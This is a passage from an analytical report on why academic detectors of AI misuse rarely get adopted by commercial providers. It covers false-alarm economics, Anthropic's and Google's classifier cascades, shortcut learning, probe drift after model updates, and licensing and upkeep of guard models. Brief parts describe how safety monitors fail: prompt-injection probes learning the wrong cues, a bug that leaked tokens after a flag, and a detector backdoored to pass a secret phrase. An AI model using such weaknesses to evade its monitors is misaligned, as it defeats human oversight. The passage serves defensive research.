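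Research on hallucinations fits the pattern. Two years after the *Nature* paper, researchers were still publishing new ways to measure disagreement among sampled answers. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that scores an answer by how common its words are in the other samples, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* offers another measure of uncertainty about meaning. Some of these may be improvements, but a provider might benefit more from a faster version of an existing method with known error rates on the provider's own traffic. An outside group can't produce that and might struggle to publish it.

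Publishing is also slower than the release of new models. OATML acknowledged that newer models than those in its *Nature* paper were already available when the paper came out. This matters little for the sampling method, which anyone can run on a new model, but a trained probe would be out of date.

The people who know how a detector works often leave. According to Brookings, companies recruited nearly 70% of AI PhD holders in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. *Semantic Entropy Probes* lists three equal contributors, and a first-page note indicates that one of them had already left the group. Such moves can help a method reach a company if the researcher keeps working on it, but someone else usually has to learn the code left behind before they can fix it.

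It is harder to establish how often a lack of money for maintenance is the obstacle. Research grants generally pay for a project with an end date, while a detector needs work for as long as models keep changing. But some funders do pay for maintenance. In 2019, for example, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative began making grants to maintain open-source software used in biology and medicine. Maintenance can also happen during work on a second paper, as the Oxford group's bug fixes did. A group with no further paper planned has less reason to look for such bugs.

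### Shared computers and researcher access

Several schemes try to give academics more of the resources they lack. The simplest is free use of a commercial API, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to selected researchers. This can cover the cost of the extra answers that semantic entropy needs, but it doesn't give researchers access to the model's activations or other users' requests. The provider can still change or withdraw the model during the project.

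The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers read and alter the activations remotely. A group with one graphics processor can use it to train a probe on a model that the group couldn't load itself. That would help to answer the question that Roy and colleagues left open about models above 7 billion parameters. The US National Science Foundation awarded the project $9 million in 2024. The service depends on public weights, so it can't offer the same access to Claude or GPT-6.

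Public computing schemes would also leave a group not knowing how often its detector raises a false alarm on a provider's live traffic, even if they were fully funded. More processors would still help, because groups could follow Raffel's advice and test a method on many models before publishing it, which would give a provider better grounds for trying it. A US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource with $2.6 billion over six years, which Brookings described as modest next to industry's spending. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in January 2024.

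## Testing a detector for live traffic: false alarms, unfamiliar inputs and cost

False alarms matter so much because almost everyone who uses a commercial service has a legitimate purpose. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are real attempts at misuse. A detector that catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests raises 95 true alarms a day and about 100,000 false ones.

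Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of attempts that the detector catches and *f* for the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

*b*·*d* / (*b*·*d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

The table keeps *b* and *d* as above and changes only *f*.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,054 |
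| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |

Catching all 100 attempts would barely change the last column. The traffic figures are invented, but people who build these systems make a similar assumption. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) treated harmful inputs as a negligible fraction of traffic when they estimated costs at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

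The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the provider does next. If it refuses every flagged request, a false-alarm rate of 1% means turning away 100,000 of 10 million legitimate requests a day. If employees spend two minutes reviewing each of those alarms, the work takes about 3,300 hours a day. Passing flagged requests to a second, more accurate detector takes only extra computation, so providers can use a first detector that raises too many false alarms to be used alone.

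### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under a plot of the share of harmful items caught against the false-positive rate. Every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% counts equally, so the range below 0.1% makes up a thousandth of the plot's width. A detector that caught no harmful requests at false-positive rates below 1%, and all of them at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.99 but catch nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

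Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic scale for the false-positive rate, so that the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. They considered reporting the detection rate at one fixed false-positive rate but found that measure too noisy. Their scale still stops at 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day in the example.

Published detectors often have higher false alarm rates than that. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares several on 105,000 samples. The guard model PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless samples and caught 49% of the jailbreaks. A classifier trained on activations caught 71% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 6.8% of the harmless samples. With a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged 3.7% and caught 60%. On 10 million harmless requests, a 0.4% rate would produce 40,000 false alarms and a 6.8% rate 680,000.

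The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives lower average false-positive rates, 0.04% and 0.01%, for two models' answers to questions from five harmless data sets. The company's researchers caution that nobody had fully checked those data sets for unsafe content, so some of the alarms may have been correct. How well these rates carry over to a commercial service depends on how closely the questions resemble its traffic.

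### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind had to deal with unfamiliar inputs when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harmful requests in this field use much the same words as everyday ones, such as a programmer's request to check code for vulnerabilities or a student's question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened.

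The training set contained only 1,928 short harmful prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 longer conversations. A university group could assemble that many examples, but it would lack the security experts who labelled Google's examples and the real traffic from which some of the harmless prompts were sampled.

The simplest probe gives each token a score, *w*·*x*, and averages the scores over the text. This works badly on long inputs. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of Google's long test prompts, the average falls to −0.999. The averaging probe missed 99% of the long harmful prompts. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

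The researchers' remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first turns each token's activations *x* into a shorter list *y*. The probe has several lists of learned weights, *v*₁ to *v*ₕ, and for each one it keeps only the highest-scoring token:

score = maxⱼ(*v*₁·*y*ⱼ) + maxⱼ(*v*₂·*y*ⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

Here *j* runs over all the tokens, so harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage's effect on the score. But in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each maximum has 900,000 chances to be high by accident. Probes trained this way missed almost no long harmful prompts, but wrongly flagged between 8% and 82% of the long harmless ones, depending on how many lists of weights they had.

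As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token counts for less.

| Detector | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
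| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax with 20 lists of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better than the selected probe, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts because the activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's processors. The differences between the best results are also uncertain because they rest on few prompts. The selected probe's 1.2%, for instance, is ten prompts out of 812.

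Kramár and colleagues also compared the designs on public data sets about subjects such as ethics and news, using an open model. The ordinary attention probe ranked at or near the top. A university group that tested only on these data sets could reasonably have recommended that probe, even though it missed 88% of long harmful prompts at Google.

To set each probe's threshold, the researchers had to decide how bad each kind of error was. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about security. A rise of one percentage point in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as a rise of ten points in missed attacks. In the example with 10 million requests, those rises are 100,000 false alarms and ten missed attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

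No calculation can show that these weights are correct. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that setting, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of short harmless prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. They considered the misses too frequent and changed the weight, after which the selected probe flagged 0.7% of the harmless prompts and missed 9% of the attacks. An outside group doesn't know which errors a provider would rather accept, so it can't choose the final threshold for the provider.

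Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would wrongly flag 70,000 of every 10 million ordinary requests. The researchers therefore placed it in a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe forwards about 8% of prompts to Gemini according to the paper's main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error overlap. Many published defences weaken when attackers adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues say theirs don't solve that problem.

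### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

A detector may work and still be far from one that a company is willing to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes guard models that check prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. Their prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

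For a later version, the researchers added many more harmless subjects to the constitution, adjusted the thresholds and built the guard models from a smaller Claude model. Compared with the unguarded model, refusals on live traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. That version covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

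The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 more refusals. Anthropic noted when it announced the system that the increase was not statistically significant. A sample of this size can show that a detector no longer refuses 44% of traffic, but is too small to distinguish reliably between refusal rates of 0.4% and 0.1%.

Sharma and colleagues presented these two figures as compatible with commercial use. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same figures had made the system less viable to deploy. An academic group might well regard a 24% increase in computation as a success, as Anthropic's researchers did at first. But a provider would have to buy roughly a quarter more computing power to serve the same customers.

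The newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. The exchange classifier made attacks harder but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute in two steps, first by using a cascade of two guard models and then by using a probe for the initial screening.

| System | Computation, compared with the older design | Live traffic refused |
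|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard model together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, and one twenty-ninth of the computation of the older design it replaces. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the model's own computation.

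The same announcement describes the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as a drop of 87%. The table suggests that the new design accounts for only part of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. Adding the probe raised the rate from 0.036% to 0.050%, but it clearly lowered the cost.

### Why a cascade saves money

The cost of a cascade per request is

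cost of the screening detector + (share passed on × cost of the second detector)

In the version with two guard models, the smaller one costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one and passes about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, and the smaller model accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little, because the system would still cost 0.333 units if the smaller model passed on none.

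Screening with a probe takes almost no extra computation. Anthropic's probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of 0.433. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

The cascade of two guard models cut costs by a factor of 5.4, but an updated version of the larger model alone would have cut them by a factor of 3. Much of the saving therefore came from better models and engineering inside the company, which no outside group could have supplied.

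A cascade also changes what counts as a good detector. Of every 10 million exchanges, Anthropic's probe would pass on 550,000, and the complete system would flag 5,000. More than 99% of the probe's alarms would lead to no refusal, so the probe would be unusable on its own at that threshold. A university group's detector that takes little compute and misses few attacks may therefore be valuable despite many false alarms, provided that the group presents it as a first screen and reports how much traffic it would pass on.

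### What shadow deployment measures

The 0.05% figure comes from the shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Such a test lets a provider find an unacceptable rate of false alarms before it affects any customer. It also exposes the detector to the odd, careless and half-finished requests that people leave out when they write test questions.

The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that the system flagged. Some of those flags may have been right, so the figure is only an upper limit on false alarms. To get the exact number, someone would have to judge the flagged exchanges one by one.

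Shadow deployment provides even less information about missed attacks. If the system flags 5,000 of 10 million requests, any attacks it missed are among the other 9,995,000, which are too many for people to read. Anthropic measured resistance to misuse separately by paying people to attack the system, for an estimated 1,736 hours in total.

### Delay while the model writes

A probe on the prompt adds no noticeable delay, and a small guard model can run at the same time as the main model. A cascade delays only the requests it passes on. Checking answers is harder to do without delay, because a separate guard model can't start on a token until the main model has produced it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put this delay at at least one step of the guard model. A probe can produce its score while the main model is still working.

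A detector that checks a streamed answer also has to make a judgement at every token, so a 1,000-token answer gives it 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. One alarm is enough to stop the stream. To prevent isolated spikes from triggering an alarm, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 neighbouring tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most, so the software stores only one number between tokens.

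The training labels caused another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those sentences low scores. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training formula so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. The new formula lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, but penalises it heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. A group that has only scored finished texts would have to redo this part of its work.

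The software around a detector can also fail. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing its scores would not have revealed the error.

### Languages, specialists and private data

A low overall false-alarm rate may hide a high one for some users. Suppose 2% of requests are in Tagalog, and a detector wrongly flags 2% of those but only 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is about 0.09%, but Tagalog speakers are wrongly refused 40 times as often as everyone else. Sharma and colleagues had language models translate and rephrase their training examples to cover more languages and styles. A university group can do the same cheaply with machine translation, but this doesn't reproduce the slang, spelling mistakes and mixtures of languages in real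 requests.

Specialists can also face more false alarms than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Anthropic's later probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the guard models did. For a company that sells its model to laboratories, the false alarm rate on scientific requests could matter more than the overall rate.

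Privacy limits testing even within a company. Google removed personal data from the traffic used for its probes. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on requests from one Google product and tested them on requests from another to see how well they worked in a different setting. Anthropic had contractors supply the harmless training examples for its first classifiers instead of using customers' conversations. Anthropic's 5,000 test conversations came from free and paying users of the chat service, so they reveal little about the requests that companies send through the API. Some of those requests may never be available for testing, because no content is stored for customers with Zero Data Retention.

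### What a detector has really learned

A detector can do well on a test set for the wrong reason. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) examined detectors that judge whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a 90-day limit on keeping personal data. The researchers trained a simple activation probe on rules and cases from 20 areas of regulation, and it reached an AUROC of 0.952. When they deleted the rules and trained it again, it reached 0.955. Using rules from an unrelated area made no difference either, but when they removed the cases and kept the rules, the score dropped to 0.563.

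The wording of the case descriptions revealed the answer. A program that only counts words, ignoring their order and meaning, scored 0.896 on the same task. Word counting did so well on four of seven public benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues concluded those four couldn't show whether a detector applies a rule.

They then built a test that can't be solved by counting words. Each set has two rules and two cases, and pairing each rule with each case gives four questions. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep them for at least a year. In one case the firm keeps records for 30 days, and in the other for 400. Keeping them for 30 days satisfies only the first rule and keeping them for 400 satisfies only the second, so the answer depends on both the rule and the case.

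The fast detectors, including guard models and the original probes, scored between 0.50 and 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The best probe trained for the new test reached 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets. It got all four answers right in 74% of those sets, compared with the 6% expected from guessing, so a machine can find the answers.

Other misuse detectors may not have this fault. Some of the guard models in the audit cannot take a rule as input, and a detector that enforces one fixed policy has less need to read one. But other researchers have found similar shortcuts in misuse detectors. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect instructions planted by an outsider in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. On the standard test, a program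 that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the texts, with no activations or words, scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, then paired each harmful example with the same conversation without the planted text. At the default threshold, the usual probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless versions across six open models. When the researchers added such versions and other harmless look-alikes to the training data, the figure fell to 17%. In applications that were not in the training data, the new probes flagged only 6% of the harmless versions, but they also caught only 58% of planted instructions written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual probes.

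*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that its main probes, when used with thresholds set on other data, blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. A low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not predict this. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

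A provider's engineer who knows these results has good reason to discount a published score, even if the research group met the usual standards of its field. To check the score, the engineer has to build new tests, which takes time away from work on the company's own detectors.

### Upkeep when the model changes

A detector that passes all these tests may stop working properly when the provider updates its model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on 16 updates of public models. They trained a probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and used the same probe and threshold on the new model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At 10 million harmless requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 100,000 to 1.5 million.

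The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main comparisons. It depends only on whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now score above the old threshold. A team that monitored only the AUROC would miss these false alarms.

Some updates did less damage. In the first group of nine comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so Shire and Kim couldn't tell which explained the contrast.

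The team can correct the false-alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe again flags 1% of them. In the first group, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target without any new labelling. Moving the threshold doesn't restore any lost ability to recognise harmful prompts, so the team still needs to test that separately.

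A provider can also train a new probe for each model, as Anthropic did when it moved from a research probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to the final one on Sonnet 4.5. Either repair has to be redone at every release, and Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted only eight weeks. A university group can't do this for a closed model, because both repairs need the new model's activations. The provider must therefore expect to maintain the detector by itself from the day of installation.

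### What a group can check by itself

Shire and Kim, at Kookmin University in Seoul, discovered the threshold problem without any company's data. Any group with access to open models can repeat their test on successive versions. It can also pair harmful examples with closely matched harmless ones, compare its detector with a word-counting program, and hold back one whole data set at a time to test the detector on unfamiliar material. Very long prompts take more computing power to test, but a group can at least measure how error rates change as prompts grow.

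The size of the harmless test set limits how low a false alarm rate a group can claim. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless requests drawn at random, the group can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. With 1,000 requests, that limit is 0.3%, which still allows 30,000 false alarms a day in the example. To show a rate below 0.05%, the group needs at least 6,000 requests, and more if any of them trigger the detector.

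WildChat, with about a million conversations, is easily large enough, and Anthropic's results suggest that it is a reasonable guide to live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three systems so that each had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the public data overestimated refusals by less than a factor of three. These results come from one company and cover one subject, weapons of mass destruction, which few ordinary conversations come near. The error could be larger for cyberattacks, because many customers use these models to write code.

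A group can also measure how many calculations its detector needs per token and what share of WildChat the detector would pass on in a cascade. A provider can then use these numbers in the formula above to estimate the cost. The group can't measure the delay inside the provider's system, where the detector would compete with other software for processors.

A small university group also can't find out how common misuse is on a particular service, how its detector handles traffic from that service's business customers, or whether it would catch anything that the provider's existing detectors miss. Anthropic's probe and guard model tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. A new detector with an excellent score adds nothing if it catches only the attacks that the provider already stops, while a weaker one may be useful because its errors are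 different. Only someone who can run the new and existing detectors on the same traffic can find this out.

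## Releasing code and weights

If a university group has published its detector, a provider's engineers can download it and compare it with their existing detectors on stored traffic, without the group's help. No customer's text leaves the company, and nobody has to negotiate a contract. A release also lets other researchers repeat the group's tests, and it lets customers of a hosted API run the detector on their own machines.

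Customers may not even need a graphics processor. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 66 million parameters that takes about 24 milliseconds per prompt on a desktop computer's ordinary processor. In tests, it blocked 77% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, many of which the researchers had picked because they looked harmful. A firm whose tool asks users to rephrase a blocked question might accept that error rate, but a provider with 10 million requests a day could not.

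### From research code to a library

At a minimum, a group can release the code behind its paper, which may do little more than reproduce the published results. Releasing a package takes more work because other people must be able to install it and call it from their own programs. If the detector is a guard model, the group can also publish the trained weights so that others don't have to train it themselves. Providers can most easily try a detector that is in a library their engineers already use, because the engineers only have to change a setting.

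Google released two versions of SynthID-Text, the watermark whose published method Anthropic has since reused. Google describes the one in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, as production-grade, and offers the one on GitHub as reference code for people who want to add the watermark to other software.

An academic watermark reached a commercial service through a library in much the same way. John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in 2023 and wrote their code, listed on Ecosyste.ms, to work with the Transformers library. Hugging Face then added the watermark to its server program, which, according to its *Text Generation Inference*, runs the company's chat service and two paid hosting products, the Inference API and Inference Endpoints. This is close to direct adoption, since the feature's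 source file credits the researchers in its copyright line.

Callers have to request the watermark through a true-or-false setting in Hugging Face's client software, and the documentation has no figures on how many do. Hugging Face now makes only minor fixes to the server program and recommends vLLM or SGLang instead. For vLLM, one watermark is available as a separate add-on package, vllm-sbw, which a host has to find and install. The value of including a detector in a library depends on how widely the library is used.

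### Guard models from research groups and companies

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known guard models from outside the large companies. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, built it with the University of Washington and Seoul National University. The model labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The refusal label helps to find needless refusals. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, an explanation of the command and a refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a harm score wouldn't distinguish them.

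The researchers compared guards by F1, which combines the share of a guard's alarms that are right with the share of cases it catches, on a scale from 0 to 100. For harmful answers, WildGuard scored 94.7, against 91.3 for GPT-4 and 90.8 for Meta's Llama Guard 2. For refusals, the scores were 92.8, 98.1 and 64.1 respectively. The refusal comparison puts Llama Guard 2 at a disadvantage, because Meta didn't design it to recognise refusals. The researchers counted every answer it judged safe as a refusal.

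The table compares WildGuard with three company releases. Most of the training-data entries come from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tested many guard models.

| Guard model | Developer and year | Parameters | Licence | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Ai2 and two universities, 2024 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0, with a research-use form | 86,759 published examples |
| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Google's Gemma terms | 10,500 examples, from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data and Google's own |
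| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | 12 billion | Llama 4 Community License | Meta's own, unpublished |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | 21 or 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's own, unpublished |

WildGuard is the only one of the four whose full training data anyone can download. This matters to providers because guards often need retraining before they work on a new task. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six released guards without retraining them, including WildGuard and small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and judged them unreliable across tasks when used this way.

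The companies have an advantage in upkeep and distribution. Meta released four generations of Llama Guard between 2023 and 2025, although in March 2026 its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still listed the 2025 version as the latest. DeepInfra sells access to it at $0.18 per million tokens, and NVIDIA lists it among its hosted models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that Discord and two other companies tested the release early, and Microsoft offers the smaller version in its model catalogue. ShieldGemma has had less attention. Its text models still build on Gemma 2, from 2024, and *Opir* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma's successor added image moderation.

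The guard model a company releases openly isn't necessarily the one that protects its own service. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation. gpt-oss-safeguard is built on the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI doesn't serve through its own API. When Google's researchers needed a second detector behind their probes, they prompted Gemini instead of using ShieldGemma, Google's open guard model.

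### Do company releases crowd out academic ones?

There is some sign that hosts prefer guard models from large companies. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) includes Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard among the guards chosen to represent "the current state of practice". A company can also pay for work that earns a research group no publication. OpenAI spent months on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, which Maginative describes as a $27 million non-profit for open safety tools, and the two organisations wrote a user guide together. But hosts may have other reasons to prefer Llama Guard 4, which accepts images and several languages, while WildGuard handles only English text.

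Research groups have also gained much from company releases, because they can't afford to train a language model from scratch. WildGuard started from a Mistral model. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists a multilingual guard, PolyGuard, that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and another that started from Llama. Some developers start from a finished guard. NVIDIA made Aegis-Guard by training Llama Guard further, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

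A company's guard model can also label training data. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who work at a small Brazilian company and nearby universities, used Llama Guard 3 to classify about 97,000 prompts, which took 7.9 hours on a graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory. They then trained much smaller models to reproduce its classifications. One with half a billion parameters blocked 70.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for Llama Guard 3, which is 16 times as large. The smaller model flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

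A copy of a guard model also reproduces its mistakes. Llama Guard 3 marked about 240 prompts as safe even though they came from two collections that contain only harmful requests. The researchers noticed the errors because they knew where the prompts came from, and they relabelled or removed those prompts. The errors would have gone unnoticed in a collection that mixed harmful and harmless requests.

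Company releases seem to make detectors cheaper to build but make it harder for an academic detector to stand out. We can't tell how many hosts would have offered WildGuard if Llama Guard hadn't existed.

### Licences and borrowed training data

Even a permissive licence can leave a company unsure whether it may use a model commercially. Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, but the download form on the same page makes users tick a box agreeing to use the model "for research purposes". A company's lawyers would have to work out which statement applies, or ask Ai2. An engineer comparing several guard models may start with one that has clearer terms.

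Training data have their own licences. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted their sources and found 75,112 prompts that they could use commercially and 22,332 that they couldn't safely put in a product. They then trained the same small network with and without the second group. Adding the restricted prompts raised its average F1 on the main test from 0.422 to 0.427 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but also raised false alarms on harmless prompts from 16.7% to 19.3%. They could therefore leave out the restricted prompts with almost no loss in performance. This was a single training run on one of their simplest models, so other detectors might lose more.

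Text that a commercial model has written or labelled is harder to avoid. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write some of WildGuard's training examples and to check the labels on others. In a sample of 500, GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers on 92% of the prompt labels and 82% of the answer labels, so using it saved a lot of human work without ruining the data.

Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), customers couldn't use output from OpenAI's models to develop models that compete with its products. They could train classifiers, provided that they didn't distribute or sell them to others. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement keeps both the ban and the exception. A group may therefore train a classifier on GPT-4's output for its own use, but the exception no longer applies if it publishes the weights.

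This doesn't prove that WildGuard broke the terms. Lawyers could argue about whether a free guard model competes with OpenAI, which offers a moderation service, and Ai2 may have had a separate agreement. The terms also bind OpenAI's customers, and a provider that downloads the finished weights didn't promise OpenAI anything about them. But the provider's lawyers still have to consider the question. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted the collections by their published licences and put WildGuard's data in the commercial group, but those licences don't settle what OpenAI's contract allows.

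A group can avoid this by having an open guard label its data, but it then has to check that guard's licence. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, anyone who trains a model on the guard's output and distributes that model must begin its name with "Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 need Meta's permission to use the guard. Another condition, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, denies companies based in the European Union a licence for Llama 4's multimodal models. It appears to cover Llama Guard 4, since that model accepts images. Companies based elsewhere may still sell products containing such models in the EU.

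The largest providers and European ones may find WildGuard's licence easier to accept than Llama Guard's. The Apache licence of gpt-oss-safeguard has none of these conditions, so that model is the simplest choice for a group that needs labels and wants a company to use the result.

### Security, support and upkeep

A provider's security team has to treat a downloaded detector as untrusted software. Some older file formats for model weights can run commands on the computer that opens them, though newer formats such as Safetensors store only the numbers. Installing a package usually also installs the packages it depends on, and an attacker could have tampered with any of them. The weights themselves are harder to check. Someone could train a detector to pass every request that contains a secret phrase, and an engineer who inspected its billions of parameters would probably not notice.

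Providers publish little about how they review free outside code, so it is unclear how often such concerns keep them from adopting a detector. What they require of paid contractors gives some idea of the standard. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* requires subcontractors to record how they decided to treat each risk and to track repairs until they are complete, which a professor with four students would struggle to do.

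A provider that uses a released detector also has no one obliged to fix it when it breaks. OpenAI promises its customers that its services will work as documented. It also promises to cover their costs if someone sues them claiming that the service infringes a patent or copyright, and its usual limit on damages doesn't apply to that promise. A research group that releases a detector under Apache 2.0 makes neither promise to the provider.

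Meta also supplies Llama Guard "as is", and companies run vLLM on similar terms, so the lack of a warranty can't be the whole explanation. But vLLM has a large community that fixes it. The licence for a small detector allows a provider to maintain it itself, but this uses up the engineering time that the free software was supposed to save.

Upkeep can stop quickly, as it did with WildGuard. The project's GitHub page offers a one-command install and an example of filtering another model's requests. But OpenTrain, a site that checks whether research code still runs, found in mid-2026 that nobody had changed the code for 563 days, which puts the last change about six months after the paper. The site also found no system that runs tests automatically when the code changes, and it couldn't determine how much of the code is tested. One of the two lead authors was at the University of Washington,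 and the other split his time between Ai2 and Seoul National University. Researchers at that stage usually move on to other projects.

Mozilla.ai, an outside organization, has since done some of the integration work by adding WildGuard to any-guardrail, a library that gives many guards the same interface. WildGuard wraps each prompt in its own wording instead of the standard template, so it works with only one of the library's ways of running models, according to the library's page on *WildGuard*. Mozilla.ai also made the software treat an unreadable verdict as unsafe, so that a formatting error can't let a harmful answer through. A provider would have to find and solve small problems like these for each research model it tried.

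### What downloads can and can't show

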